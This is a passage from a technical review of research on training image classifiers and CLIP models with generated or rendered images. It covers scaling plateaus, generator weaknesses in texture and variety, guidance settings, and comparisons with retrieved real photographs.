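Sariyildiz and colleagues had already seen accuracy level off similarly with a different network and 100 of the ImageNet classes. Training on a synthetic set as large as the real one gave 64.8% accuracy. Ten times as many images raised this to 72.4%, twenty times gave no further gain, and fifty times, or over 6 million images, gave 73.3%. Training on the real set gave 87.4%.

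Adding images does not make up for newer generators' weakness with class-name prompts. Adamkiewicz and colleagues varied the number of images per class and found that several recent models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, scaled much worse with class names than with captions. Scaling was also worse when they generated several images from each caption, so with these models an added image helps more if it comes from a new prompt.

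The plateau also depends on how the experimenters choose the images. Askari-Hemmat and colleagues fixed the number of training steps and got better results from 640,000 images generated to be hard for the classifier than from 13 million generated in advance.

### Classes the generator gets wrong

An average over a thousand classes hides large differences between them. Fan and colleagues generated images using Stable Diffusion with caption prompts, fitted a separate line for each class, and described three groups. "Easy" classes reach good accuracy with few images and keep improving. "Scaling" classes start with low accuracy but improve quickly as images are added. "Poor" classes also start with low accuracy, and it stays low as images are added.

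For some of the scaling classes, such as bighorn sheep and spotlights, classifiers trained on synthetic images did better than classifiers trained on the same number of photographs. This was true even when the whole training set had fewer than a million images, and the gap widened as the training sets grew.

The classes with poor results explain much of the overall deficit. The researchers list 40 of them for each generator, and five appear on all three lists: the European green lizard, the night snake, the eastern hog-nosed snake, the tape player and the space bar of a keyboard. About half of Muse's list consists of dog breeds. For these classes, the generators often draw something similar but wrong, such as another kind of snake. More images from the same prompts repeat the mistake, as with the papillons.

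Classes with more recognizable images tended to have higher scaling exponents, while diversity had almost no relation to the exponent. More diversity often helped in the comparisons of whole datasets, but the settings in the per-class analysis were already fairly diverse, so the remaining differences between classes came mostly from whether the images showed the intended class. Fan and colleagues also warn that diversity is a noisier measure for a single class.

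The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, and recognizability was measured with a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, which could reject a correct image of a snake because the style or background is unusual. Some class names are also ambiguous. "Cassette player" and "tape player" are separate ImageNet classes, and both are on Stable Diffusion's list of poor classes. The names don't specify which machines belong in which class, so even a generator that made flawless images could produce the wrong machine.

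### Rendered images

With a renderer, the designer chooses the 3D model and so knows what each image shows. In *A New Benchmark*, Tang and Jia (2023) rendered objects from ten classes with random positions, surfaces, lighting, camera angles and backgrounds. They trained classifiers on the renderings alone and tested them on new renderings and on real photographs.

As the number of training images was repeatedly doubled, up to 12.8 million, accuracy on new renderings became nearly perfect, but accuracy on photographs hardly changed over the last few doublings. A ResNet-50 trained on 120,000 renderings, each used many times, got 87.6% of new renderings and 23.4% of photographs right. Another, trained on 12.8 million renderings, each used once, got 98.2% and 25.0% right. Both networks trained for the same number of steps, so the difference comes from the variety of images, not longer training.

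Using about a hundred times as many renderings therefore raised accuracy on photographs by less than two points. Randomly cropping and recolouring the original 120,000 renderings raised it by almost 19 points, to 42.2%. Gains also shrank as the networks got larger. Tang and Jia conclude that more images and larger models eventually stop helping, and that the remedy is to make the renderings more realistic or adapt the model to real images. The plateau they found is specific to ten classes and one rendering method, but the experiment shows that a model can become highly accurate on synthetic images while improving little on real ones.

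Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021), in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*, included such a floor in the formula they fitted. They pretrained networks on renderings and then fine-tuned them on about 1% of a real dataset, which for ImageNet meant some 12,000 photographs. The error after fine-tuning followed the form

error ≈ A · D^(−k) + E

where D is the number of renderings. They call the floor E the transfer gap. They fitted the curves to sets of 1,000 to 64,000 renderings. In a further test with up to 1.28 million, the results still followed the law.

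The floor depends on the amount of real data used for fine-tuning. Their full formula is

error ≈ δ · (γ + D^(−k)) · s^(−β)

where s is the number of real images and δ, γ and β are constants. With unlimited renderings, the error is δ · γ · s^(−β), which still falls as s grows. This is because fine-tuning adjusts the whole network and can gradually undo what it learned wrongly from the renderings. It also means that with plenty of real images, pretraining on renderings makes little difference to the absolute error.

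Mikami and colleagues found that the floor was lower for larger networks, falling as they went from an 18-layer ResNet to a 152-layer one. More varied renderings usually lowered it too. Putting several objects in each picture and randomizing the lights and backgrounds lowered the floor, although the network then needed more images to get close to it. Adding textures to the objects raised the floor. The researchers suspect that the network could identify textured objects by their surfaces and so did not have to learn their shapes.

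### Sketches, artworks and new tasks

Synthetic training images do much better when the test images are not ordinary photographs. Fan and colleagues tested their classifiers on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions, and on ImageNet-Sketch. The model trained on 1.3 million real photographs scored 42.2% and 31.2%, respectively. One trained on a million Stable Diffusion images, generated using 80 prompt templates, scored 52.9% and 33.5%. With 64 million images, it reached 69.3% and 44.7%.

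This is a large advantage, but the prompts account for much of it. Bansal and Grover (2023), in *Leaving Reality to Imagination*, used 80 such templates and point out that some are for sketches and renditions. A classifier trained on the resulting images has already seen the kind of image in the test. When the prompts were class names alone, a classifier trained on 64 million images scored 52.5% on ImageNet-R and 32.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, a smaller lead on the first and almost none on the second. Stable Diffusion tends to draw pirate ships as illustrations, which is a fault when the test consists of photographs but may help on these two datasets.

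On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, training on real images still gave higher accuracy (18.7%) than training on a synthetic set of any size (at most 16.4%).

Bansal and Grover also added 1.3 million generated images to the full real training set. Accuracy rose by about 15 points on both ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch but did not change on the ordinary validation photographs. The generated images thus supplied kinds of picture that the real set lacked. Training on the generated images alone gave only about 30% accuracy on the validation photographs.

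Training on synthetic images can also produce features that are useful for other tasks. Sariyildiz and colleagues took networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on top of each for ten new datasets of real photographs. The network trained on synthetic images overtook the one trained on real images once it had ten times as many images. With fifty times as many, its accuracy on the new datasets averaged 63.2%, against 58.4% for the network trained on real images, although it was 14 points worse at recognizing the original classes. One likely reason is that the linear classifier learns from correctly labelled photographs, so wrong labels in the synthetic set do less damage.

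Fan and colleagues ran a similar test with all thousand classes and fifteen datasets, and training on synthetic images never gave higher average accuracy than training on real ones. Their best Stable Diffusion setting reached 75.8% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for real photographs. In the smaller experiment, the real set had only about 127,000 photographs, which made it easier for synthetic images to do better.

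### Learning from captions

A CLIP model learns from captions instead of class labels. Its image encoder and text encoder are trained together so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. In zero-shot classification, the model classifies a photograph with no further training by picking the class description whose vector is closest to the photograph's.

Fan and colleagues took up to 371 million real captions from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and generated a picture for each with Stable Diffusion. They trained CLIP models on the synthetic pictures, on the original pictures, or on both. In the third case, the model saw one of the two pictures at random each time a caption came up, so it trained for the same number of steps as the others. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent:

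| Captions | 15 datasets: synthetic | 15 datasets: real | 15 datasets: both | ImageNet: synthetic | ImageNet: real | ImageNet: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 7.9 | 9.9 | 16.5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| 8 million | 27.4 | 41.5 | 45.6 | 29.0 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| 64 million | 42.5 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 55.1 | 56.4 |
| 371 million | 48.8 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 55.7 | 66.8 | 66.6 |

With a million captions, adding a synthetic image for each one raised average accuracy from 9.9% to 16.5%. Adding a second million real pairs instead would have raised it to 17.6%, so the synthetic images were almost as good as more real data. With 371 million captions, adding synthetic images raised average accuracy by only 0.4 points and slightly lowered accuracy on ImageNet. This fits the theoretical result that a generator has to match the real images more closely as the number of real images grows.

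Synthetic images fell less far behind real ones here than in ordinary classification, and the loss followed a straight line up to about 64 million captions. But the gap on ImageNet grew from nothing at one million captions to 11 points at 371 million. The gap also varied greatly between datasets. On STL-10, the largest synthetic set gave 95.7% accuracy and the largest real set 97.0%. On CIFAR-10, which has nearly the same classes but much smaller and blurrier images, they gave 51.9% and 93.9%. The synthetic training images evidently showed the objects well enough for the model to recognize them, but rarely at such low quality.

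*SynthCLIP* (Hammoud, Itani and colleagues, 2024) replaced the captions as well. A language model wrote captions for concepts from a list of more than 500,000, and Stable Diffusion generated images from them. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet rose from 9.5% with 3 million synthetic pairs to 18.5% with 8.8 million and 30.5% with 30 million, compared with 33.6% for a model trained on 8.8 million real pairs. With a linear classifier trained on top of the frozen image encoder, the model trained on 30 million synthetic pairs averaged 75.0% over nine datasets, and the model trained on real pairs averaged 76.7%. The synthetic-data model matched the real-data model at learning new classes from a few examples and was better at finding the right image for a caption (61.7% to 58.9%).

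The invented captions may cause much of the shortfall on ImageNet. Fan and colleagues got 35.7% accuracy when they generated images for the real captions of the same web collection. They used a different training recipe and possibly a larger set, so the two results are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that realistic captions matter at least as much as realistic images.

The largest experiment of this kind, *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data* (2023), trained a network on 600 million synthetic images, four for each of 150 million synthetic captions. The network learned to give similar features to images generated from the same caption, so it needed no class labels. After fine-tuning on real ImageNet photographs, it reached 85.8% accuracy, and a larger version reached 87.9%. On several other classification datasets, it performed about as well as DINOv2, a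 leading model trained on real photographs without labels. These scores aren't comparable with the 54% for classifiers trained on synthetic images alone, because the last stage of training used real, labelled photographs.

### Small real datasets

Training on 64 million Stable Diffusion images generated from caption prompts gives higher accuracy on ImageNet-V2 than training on up to about 450,000 real photographs. Fan and colleagues likewise say that synthetic images are most useful for ImageNet when there are fewer than 500,000 real ones. But the captions describe photographs from the full real training set, and someone with few photographs would have few captions. Images generated from class names, which anyone can use, match only a little over 250,000 photographs.

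Adding synthetic images to a small set of real ones does not always raise accuracy. In *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025), adding real images to a fixed synthetic set clearly raised test accuracy, but adding synthetic images to a fixed real set clearly raised it in only one case, a network for detecting weld defects.

In a more recent experiment, Karthikeyan, Unger and Eilertsen (2026) trained the generator itself, a diffusion model, on the 130,000 real photographs in a 100-class subset of ImageNet (*Representation-Conditioned Diffusion Models for Guided Training Data Generation*). Instead of a prompt, they gave it a vector of 768 numbers that DINOv2 had computed from one of the photographs. The generator started from different noise each time, so it produced many pictures similar in content to that photograph.

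A classifier trained on synthetic images labeled 69.4% of real test images correctly, compared with 77.3% for one trained on the same number of photographs. Tripling the number of synthetic images raised its accuracy above that of the classifier trained on photographs, and quadrupling it raised accuracy to 79.3%. When the generator received only the class label, accuracy never exceeded 68.5%, however many images it made.

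This is partly because every real photograph served as a starting point, so the synthetic set inherited the variety of the real one. DINOv2 also contributed knowledge from the many other photographs it was trained on. Mixup, a standard technique that blends pairs of training images, raised accuracy to 81.6% with the real photographs alone, so the synthetic set's result does not show that synthetic images are better than the originals.

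### What a fitted curve cannot show

The line that Fan and colleagues fitted has no term for an error floor. If there is a floor, it lowers the fitted exponent, because a curve that is levelling off looks like a flatter straight line over a short range. In an invented example, a generator with no floor and an exponent of 0.2 gives nearly the same curve over such a range as one with a floor of 0.91 and an exponent of 0.3, which is about the exponent for real photographs.

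| Synthetic images | Loss with no floor, exponent 0.2 | Loss with a floor of 0.91, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 125,000 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 500,000 | 3.03 | 2.95 |
| 4 million | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 64 million | 1.15 | 1.38 |
| unlimited | 0 | 0.91 |

The two losses differ by at most 3% between 125,000 and 4 million images, the range of the published fit, and ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a difference that small. But more images from the first generator will keep lowering the loss, if slowly, while improving on the second's loss will soon require different images. The likely causes also differ. In theory, including kinds of image in the wrong proportions can make the slope flatter, while leaving some kinds out can put a floor under the loss.

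Adding a floor to the formula does not solve the problem, because there are then three numbers to estimate from the same data. Mikami and colleagues had seven dataset sizes for each curve and could not get stable estimates of A and k together, so they fixed A at 0.48, the median over all their experiments, and fitted the other two. Their estimates of the floor therefore depend partly on that choice.

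Claims that gains from synthetic data show no sign of levelling off often rest on even shorter ranges of training-set size. In *Scientific Image Synthesis* (2026), accuracy on a reasoning task rose from 43.9% to 46.1% as the training set grew from 50 to 1,400 synthetic images, "without observable saturation". The weakest Stable Diffusion setting, with class names and default guidance, also gained almost three points between 125,000 and 500,000 images, but only 3.5 more by 64 million. *GMAIL* (2026) reports a clear scaling trend for finding images and captions, based on three training sets of increasing size. But the sets took their captions from different collections, so their content changed along with their size.

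Testing larger datasets helps measure a generator's error floor only if nothing else limits the model. The curves that run to 64 million images flatten, but they come from ViT-B, which was already too small at 8 million. Measuring the floor would require enlarging the network along with the dataset until neither made any further difference.

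## How generated images differ from real ones

A flattening curve shows that adding more generated images has stopped helping, but it doesn't show what is wrong with them. To find out, Adamkiewicz and colleagues kept the number of images fixed and compared open text-to-image models released from 2022 to 2025. They then removed one kind of information at a time, such as texture, from the training and test images. They give the number of models as fourteen in their conclusion but list thirteen in their results table.

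Each model generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, at a guidance scale of 2. A separate ResNet-50 was trained on each model's images alone, then tested on the 10,000 real validation photographs of the same classes.

### Newer models, less useful images

The table gives the results for class-name prompts. It leaves out three distilled models, which are trained to imitate a slower model in a few denoising steps. The last two columns come from separate experiments on locating and outlining objects.

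| Training images | Year | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on new images from the same source | Detection score | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | – | 73.0% | 73.0% | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 45.5% | 79.6% | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 2023 | 30.5% | 51.6% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 2023 | 30.5% | 83.2% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 39.4% | 92.6% | 11.0 | 40.2 |
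| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 2024 | 38.9% | 94.6% | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2024 | 28.2% | 77.6% | – | – |
| Sana | 2024 | 22.1% | 97.3% | – | – |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 19.3% | 95.5% | 6.5 | 27.9 |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 24.7% | 93.3% | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 9.9% | 97.9% | 3.1 | 12.6 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5, the oldest model, gave the best training images, and Qwen-Image, the newest, gave the worst. The decline between them was uneven. Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than two older models, and the large version of 3.5 did worse than the medium one. The distilled models scored between 10.3% and 16.1%, each lower than its slower counterpart.

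Accuracy also tended to fall as the generators' scores for following prompts rose, both for the ResNet-50 and for three other network designs. GenEval, one of those scores, checks whether a picture has the objects, colours, positions and counts that the prompt asks for. A model can do well on such a test and still be a poor source of training data when the prompt is short, because a prompt like "school bus" doesn't specify the view, weather or background. In the sample pictures, the newer models tended to show the whole object, centred against a blurred or plain background.

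The detection and segmentation results agree with the classification results. Adamkiewicz and colleagues reused the class-name images from five of the generators for these tests, and a separate model, SAM3, supplied the boxes and outlines for both real and synthetic images. The detection score is average precision, which measures how well a model finds objects and places boxes around them. The segmentation score is the average overlap between predicted and reference outlines, and both scores run from 0 to 100. Stable Diffusion 1.5 again came first among the generators and Qwen-Image last, but Flux-dev and Lumina 2.0 swapped places.

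The three tasks use the same synthetic images, so they aren't three independent tests. The detection and segmentation networks started from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet photographs. That should have helped them with real test images, yet the segmentation network trained on Qwen-Image pictures scored only 12.6, compared with 75.2 for the one trained on photographs.

All of these models are open, and companies may train and tune their closed models differently. The comparison by Fan and colleagues included two closed models, Imagen and Muse, but both are about as old as Stable Diffusion 1.5. A more recent study, *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (2026), trains networks on images from Google's closed model Nano Banana and tests them on real cases of pneumonia, kidney stones and retinal detachment. These tasks differ too much from ImageNet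 to show whether the decline extends to closed models.

### Realistic pictures in an unrealistic set

The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures got 97.9% of new Qwen-Image pictures right but only 9.9% of photographs, so its low accuracy on photographs doesn't mean that training failed. A classifier trained on photographs got only 73.0% of new photographs right, so the 200 classes are much easier to tell apart in Qwen-Image's pictures than in real ones. However, training images that are about as hard to classify as photographs can still give low accuracy on photographs. A classifier trained on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large got 77.6% of new images from that model right, but only 28.2% of photographs.

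Adamkiewicz and colleagues also trained a classifier on photographs and tested it on synthetic images, where it did comparatively well. It recognized images from newer image generators increasingly easily, even as those images became less useful for training.

The same asymmetry appears with three generators from late 2025. Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026), in *GenSyn10*, used them to make 60,000 images of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, reduced to CIFAR-10's 32 by 32 pixels. Of 17 classifiers trained on the real photographs, the best recognized 96.86% of the synthetic images without further training. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on synthetic images raised its accuracy on synthetic images from 84.73% to 98.73% but cut its accuracy on photographs from 93.66% to 52.02%. The prompts varied the scene, viewpoint, lighting and action, so the drop can't be the result of prompting with class names alone.

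One vision transformer, however, kept its accuracy on photographs, which was 94.97% before fine-tuning and 95.12% after. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned it with a lower learning rate than they used for the ResNet-50, which may have protected what it had learned from photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the network's design.

A set of generated images can misrepresent real ones even when every picture in it looks right. For example, suppose that 60% of real photographs of school buses show the side, 30% the front and 10% the back, and that a generator exaggerates what is typical, making each view's share proportional to the fourth power of its real share. It would then produce 94% side views, 6% front views and fewer than one back view per thousand images.

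Each of these pictures could pass for a photograph, but as a set they differ from real photographs in how often each view occurs. Judging them one at a time doesn't reveal this difference. Neither does testing them with a classifier trained on photographs, which recognizes them easily because most show the view it recognizes best. But the back of a bus appears in one real photograph in ten and hardly ever in the generated pictures, so a classifier trained on the generated pictures has few examples of that view to learn from.

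Coverage and density can detect this fault. Adamkiewicz and colleagues computed both from CLIP features and found that accuracy on photographs tended to rise with coverage and fall with density. Many of the least useful sets had high density and low coverage. Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Sana were low on both, which indicates a broader shift away from photographs. For example, Stable Diffusion XL tends towards illustration when the prompt doesn't specify a style.

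They then replaced the class names with detailed captions, which a language model had written from the real training photographs. Coverage rose and density fell, most of all for the generators that had done badly with class names. (The paper's introduction describes the captioned sets as more compact, but its results and the project page both report the opposite.)

### Texture and fine detail

Poor variety explains only part of the gap. To separate shape from texture, Adamkiewicz and colleagues converted the real and synthetic images into depth maps, which record only how far each point is from the camera. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on depth maps has to rely on shape and layout. To test texture, they used BagNet, which examines patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a bus.

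The accuracy gap between training on synthetic images and training on real ones was smallest for depth maps, larger for ordinary images and largest for patches. Unrealistic texture explains this better than lost information does. Removing information usually lowers accuracy for both kinds of training image, which could narrow the gap for depth maps, but patches also contain less information than whole images, and their gap was wider. The generators also differ in how well they reproduce shape, since those that did better with ordinary images also did better with depth maps.

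A second pair of tests split the images by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a large area, such as a sky that lightens towards the horizon. High frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next, such as fur or film grain. In photographs, the amplitude S falls with the frequency f roughly as

S(f) ∝ f^(−α)

where α is a positive constant. If α is 1, doubling the frequency halves the amplitude.

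Images from generative adversarial networks such as StyleGAN departed from this pattern, leaving high-frequency traces that detectors could find, as Khan and colleagues recount. In 2023, Corvi and colleagues observed that images from diffusion models deviate from it too, often with a shift towards high frequencies. Convolutional networks rely heavily on high frequencies, so Adamkiewicz and colleagues expected errors at those frequencies to be especially harmful.

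The experiment supported this. Training and testing on low frequencies only gave results that closely followed those for ordinary images. With high frequencies only, the gap to real data was wider, particularly for the generators that otherwise did best. Detailed captions helped with shape and low frequencies but made little difference to texture and high frequencies. A caption can place the bus on a wet road in front of a school, but it doesn't control fine detail such as the grain of the tarmac.

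Some of the damage comes from the autoencoder, the part of a generator that compresses images and turns the compressed version back into pixels. To measure it, Adamkiewicz and colleagues passed real photographs through the autoencoders of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and Flux without generating new images. They trained classifiers on the result and tested them on unaltered photographs. When the classifiers used only high frequencies, accuracy fell from 51.6% to between 37.1% and 37.7%. When they used only low frequencies, it fell from 64.5% to about 63%. The paper's methods section swaps the definitions of the two filters. Compression mainly harms fine detail, so these results make sense only if the high-pass images keep that detail.

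Re-encoding ordinary images lowered accuracy only from 73.0% to about 70%. The autoencoder therefore accounts for about 3 of the 27.5 points that separate Stable Diffusion 1.5 from real data. Autoencoders also can't explain why Flux-dev's images are so much less useful than Stable Diffusion 1.5's, because the two models' autoencoders do almost exactly the same damage.

Texture also differs from one generator to the next. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four recent open models the same prompts and trained classifiers to identify which model had made each picture. A small network using only 38 texture statistics was right 99.76% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Classifiers using depth maps were right 87.72% of the time, and those using silhouettes 59.50%. People were right only 62.61% of the time, even though they had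 to choose between just two models. If four models produce such different textures from the same prompts, at most one of them can match the textures of photographs.

When Peng and colleagues shrank the images to 8 by 8 pixels, removing the fine detail, a classifier still identified the source 99.21% of the time, so the generators must also differ in their broad patterns of colour and brightness. Yet these low-frequency patterns transferred comparatively well in experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues, so a detectable difference need not reduce accuracy much, as was also the case with the detectors of Odunlami and colleagues.

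Not all generators leave the same trace. In experiments by Khan and colleagues, detectors caught 97% to 99.9% of cases when their training data included images from the same generators, but only 79% to 96% when it did not. A correction that removes one generator's typical trace might therefore not work for another.

### How much guidance and prompts explain

Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a guidance scale of 2 as their standard, but the same scale can affect generators differently. In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) varied the scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on 500 synthetic images for each of 100 ImageNet classes, generated from short prompts such as "a close-up photo of a" followed by the class name. When trained on the same number of photographs instead, the network reached 77.1% accuracy.

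In the table, "none" means a guidance scale of 1, which gives the prompt its ordinary influence. The fourth column shows how often a classifier trained on photographs recognized the intended class. Recall resembles coverage, but its spheres are drawn around the synthetic images. Each sphere reaches to the fifth-nearest synthetic image of the same class, and recall is the share of real images that fall inside these spheres.

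| Generator | Guidance | Accuracy on photographs | Intended class recognized | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | default | 30.0% | 91% | 0.039 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | none | 49.8% | 60% | 0.331 |
| FLUX.2-klein | default | 23.6% | 79% | 0.037 |
| FLUX.2-klein | none | 45.1% | 61% | 0.492 |
| Z-Image | default | 17.6% | 89% | 0.033 |
| Z-Image | none | 45.6% | 69% | 0.386 |

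As in the comparison by Fan and colleagues, weaker guidance made the images harder to recognize but better for training. Removing guidance raised accuracy by 20 to 28 points. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium gained just as much, from 21.1% to 44.9%. A large part of the newer models' deficit therefore comes from a setting the experimenter can change. But with these prompts, the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 still led, reaching 52.1% at a guidance scale of 2, more than any newer generator at any setting tested.

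Bartkowiak and colleagues also varied when guidance was active. For FLUX.2-klein, guidance throughout the 50 denoising steps lowered performance by 21.4 points. Guidance in the first 10 steps alone lowered it by 17.5 points, while guidance that began after step 20 did not lower it. Because the early steps mainly set a picture's layout and the later ones refine it, these results suggest that guidance does harm mostly by making the pictures' contents too similar, and only a little through texture.

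Longer prompts can restore some of the variety, but the source of the text matters. The next table compares class names with two kinds of longer prompt. A language model wrote one kind from the class name and a few hints about scene and viewpoint, and the other with real training photographs as input. The first two generators ran at a guidance scale of 2 and the third without guidance. The last generator is the distilled version of the third.

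| Generator | Class names | Descriptions written without photographs | Captions of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 52.1% | 50.2% | 57.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 49.5% | 50.3% | 57.2% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 45.1% | 42.9% | 63.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein, distilled | 17.1% | 37.9% | 55.0% |

With captions of real photographs as prompts, the newer model overtakes both older ones. It follows prompts better, which helps once the prompts contain the variety that the training set needs. Descriptions written without photographs greatly improved the distilled model, which had very little variety of its own, but did not help the other three. The captions were longer than these descriptions, at five or six sentences instead of three or four, so length may explain some of the difference. More likely, the captions carry over the mix of views and settings in the real dataset. Adamkiewicz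 and colleagues call such captions a best case because they require real photographs.

Even in this best case, FLUX.2-klein remains 14 points below real data. Captions barely improve texture, so texture may well account for part of the gap, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of everything else a caption leaves out.

The original study used only 100,000 images per generator, so larger sets might have changed the result. Bartkowiak and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with all 1,000 ImageNet classes and class-name prompts. Distilled FLUX.2-klein gave 8.4% accuracy with 100 images per class and the same with 1,281, despite correspondingly longer training. At the larger size, the slower version without guidance reached 37.2%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 without guidance reached 44.1%. The older generator therefore keeps its advantage at the full size of ImageNet.

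Bartkowiak and colleagues compared 186 synthetic sets, made with different generators and settings, to find out which measurements predict a set's value for training. They ranked the sets within each family of generators and correlated the ranks with accuracy on photographs, where 1 is perfect agreement and −1 a perfect reversal. Recall had a correlation of 0.87. Coverage had a correlation of only 0.30 when measured with the same features as recall, and 0.63 when measured with CLIP's. The correlations for density and recognizability were −0.59 and −0.54, so sets of more typical, more recognizable pictures tended to be worse for training.

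The share of an image's energy at high frequencies was uncorrelated with accuracy (0.01), so a quick check of the frequency spectrum won't identify a good generator. This is compatible with the filter experiments, because an image can have the right amount of fine detail in the wrong patterns.

Recall also has limits. Its spheres grow when the synthetic images are far apart, so a high score can reflect their spread as well as their resemblance to real images. The 186 sets also share prompts and random starting points, so they are not fully independent. The correlation was only 0.20 among the Stable Diffusion XL sets. When Bartkowiak and colleagues modified two generators to increase variety, the classes with the largest gains in recall did not reliably have the largest gains in accuracy.

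## Comparisons with retrieved real images and ordinary augmentation

Synthetic images can improve accuracy without being worth the effort of generating them. Someone with the resources to generate, filter and train on half a million images could instead search for real ones, or crop, mirror and recolour the photographs they already have. A few studies have compared these options side by side.

### Retrieving images from the generator's own training set

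Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-2B, a collection of two billion captioned web images. *Learning Vision from Models Rivals Learning Vision from Data*, the 600-million-image experiment, nevertheless found that a network trained on Stable Diffusion's images could outperform a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B itself. Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* that the synthetic images were made for the test tasks, while the real ones were a general collection. To separate the effect of using synthetic images from the effect of targeting the tasks, they selected the LAION-2B images that suited each task and trained on those.

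They retrieved images in two ways. For classes that captions tend to name, such as "Airbus A320", they took every image whose caption contained the class name. For vaguer classes, such as a "lined" texture, they turned the class name into search phrases and took the images whose picture or caption had a CLIP vector closest to those of the phrases. They then removed copies of test images and kept, for each class, the 30% of images with the highest CLIP similarity to the class name. For the synthetic sets, they used a language model to write captions for each class, generated images from the captions with Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 2, and applied the same 30% filter.

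Geng and colleagues then fine-tuned a CLIP image encoder on one kind of image or the other, for five tasks: ImageNet, textures, aircraft models, car models and flowers. They tested each encoder directly, and again after training a linear classifier on top of it with the task's own labelled photographs. Aircraft was the task where synthetic images helped most:

| Images used for fine-tuning | Aircraft accuracy with a linear classifier |
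|---|---|
| None | 64.9% |
| 139,000 synthetic | 68.7% |
| 250,000 synthetic | 70.7% |
| 500,000 synthetic | about 72% |
| 15,000 retrieved | about 72% |
| 139,000 retrieved | 82.7% |

Matching the encoder trained on 15,000 retrieved real images took 500,000 synthetic ones, and the two encoders were equal only with the linear classifier on top. Without the classifier, the encoder trained on synthetic images got 28.9% right and the one trained on retrieved images got 39.5%.

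On the other four tasks, retrieved images did at least as well as synthetic ones at every size. For textures, 110,000 synthetic images raised direct accuracy from 56.3% to 59.6%, but larger sets brought it down again. For ImageNet, cars and flowers, synthetic images lowered direct accuracy, and adding more lowered it further. Combining the two kinds of image didn't help either, as accuracy fell when Geng and colleagues added synthetic aircraft images to the 139,000 retrieved ones.

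To find out why, they added noise to each retrieved photograph and had Stable Diffusion remove it, which keeps the content but introduces the generator's artifacts. On aircraft, even the smallest amount of noise lowered accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy held up until the noise was fairly strong. Even at that strength, the altered photographs were much better training images than the fully synthetic ones, so wrong content matters as well as artifacts. Many synthetic A320s, for example, had the wrong number of engines or misplaced wheels, and the synthetic flutes hardly looked like flutes.

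The filter missed many of these errors. An appendix to *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* reports that CLIP rated the synthetic images at least as highly as the retrieved ones on average, including flutes that were obviously wrong. The appendix also rules out the simpler explanation for the gap that retrieval had found the benchmarks' own training photographs. Removing near-copies of those photographs took out 1.9% of the retrieved images on average and hardly changed the results. Using prompts based on the retrieved images' captions did not close the gap either.

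Burg, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Image Retrieval Outperforms Diffusion Models on Data Augmentation*, had reached a similar result a year earlier with a different design. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on a tenth of ImageNet, about 127,000 photographs, and doubled the set in various ways:

| Images added | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.2% |
| Stable Diffusion, best prompts | 60.9% |
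| Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on the photographs | 61.2% |
| Retrieved from the generator's training data | 62.6% |
| More ImageNet photographs | 70.2% |

Retrieval beat the best generator by only 1.4 points, but Burg and colleagues estimate that matching it would take four to five times as many generated images. Adding more ImageNet photographs gained 13 points, while adding retrieved images gained 5.4, so retrieval is no substitute for properly collected data. Some retrieved images also had the wrong label. For example, the search engine returned the wrong kind of image for "papillon", as the generator had.

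### Whether a generator can add information

Geng and colleagues base their scepticism on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose that the generated images S depend on the visual world W only through the generator's training set T. Then

I(W; S) ≤ I(W; T)

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Whatever the generator does with T, its output can't reveal more about the world than T does. (The same question arises when a language model writes training text from a fixed set of documents.)

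The premise is only roughly true here, because some knowledge came from outside LAION-2B. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a text encoder that OpenAI trained on a different collection of images, and a language model generated the captions.

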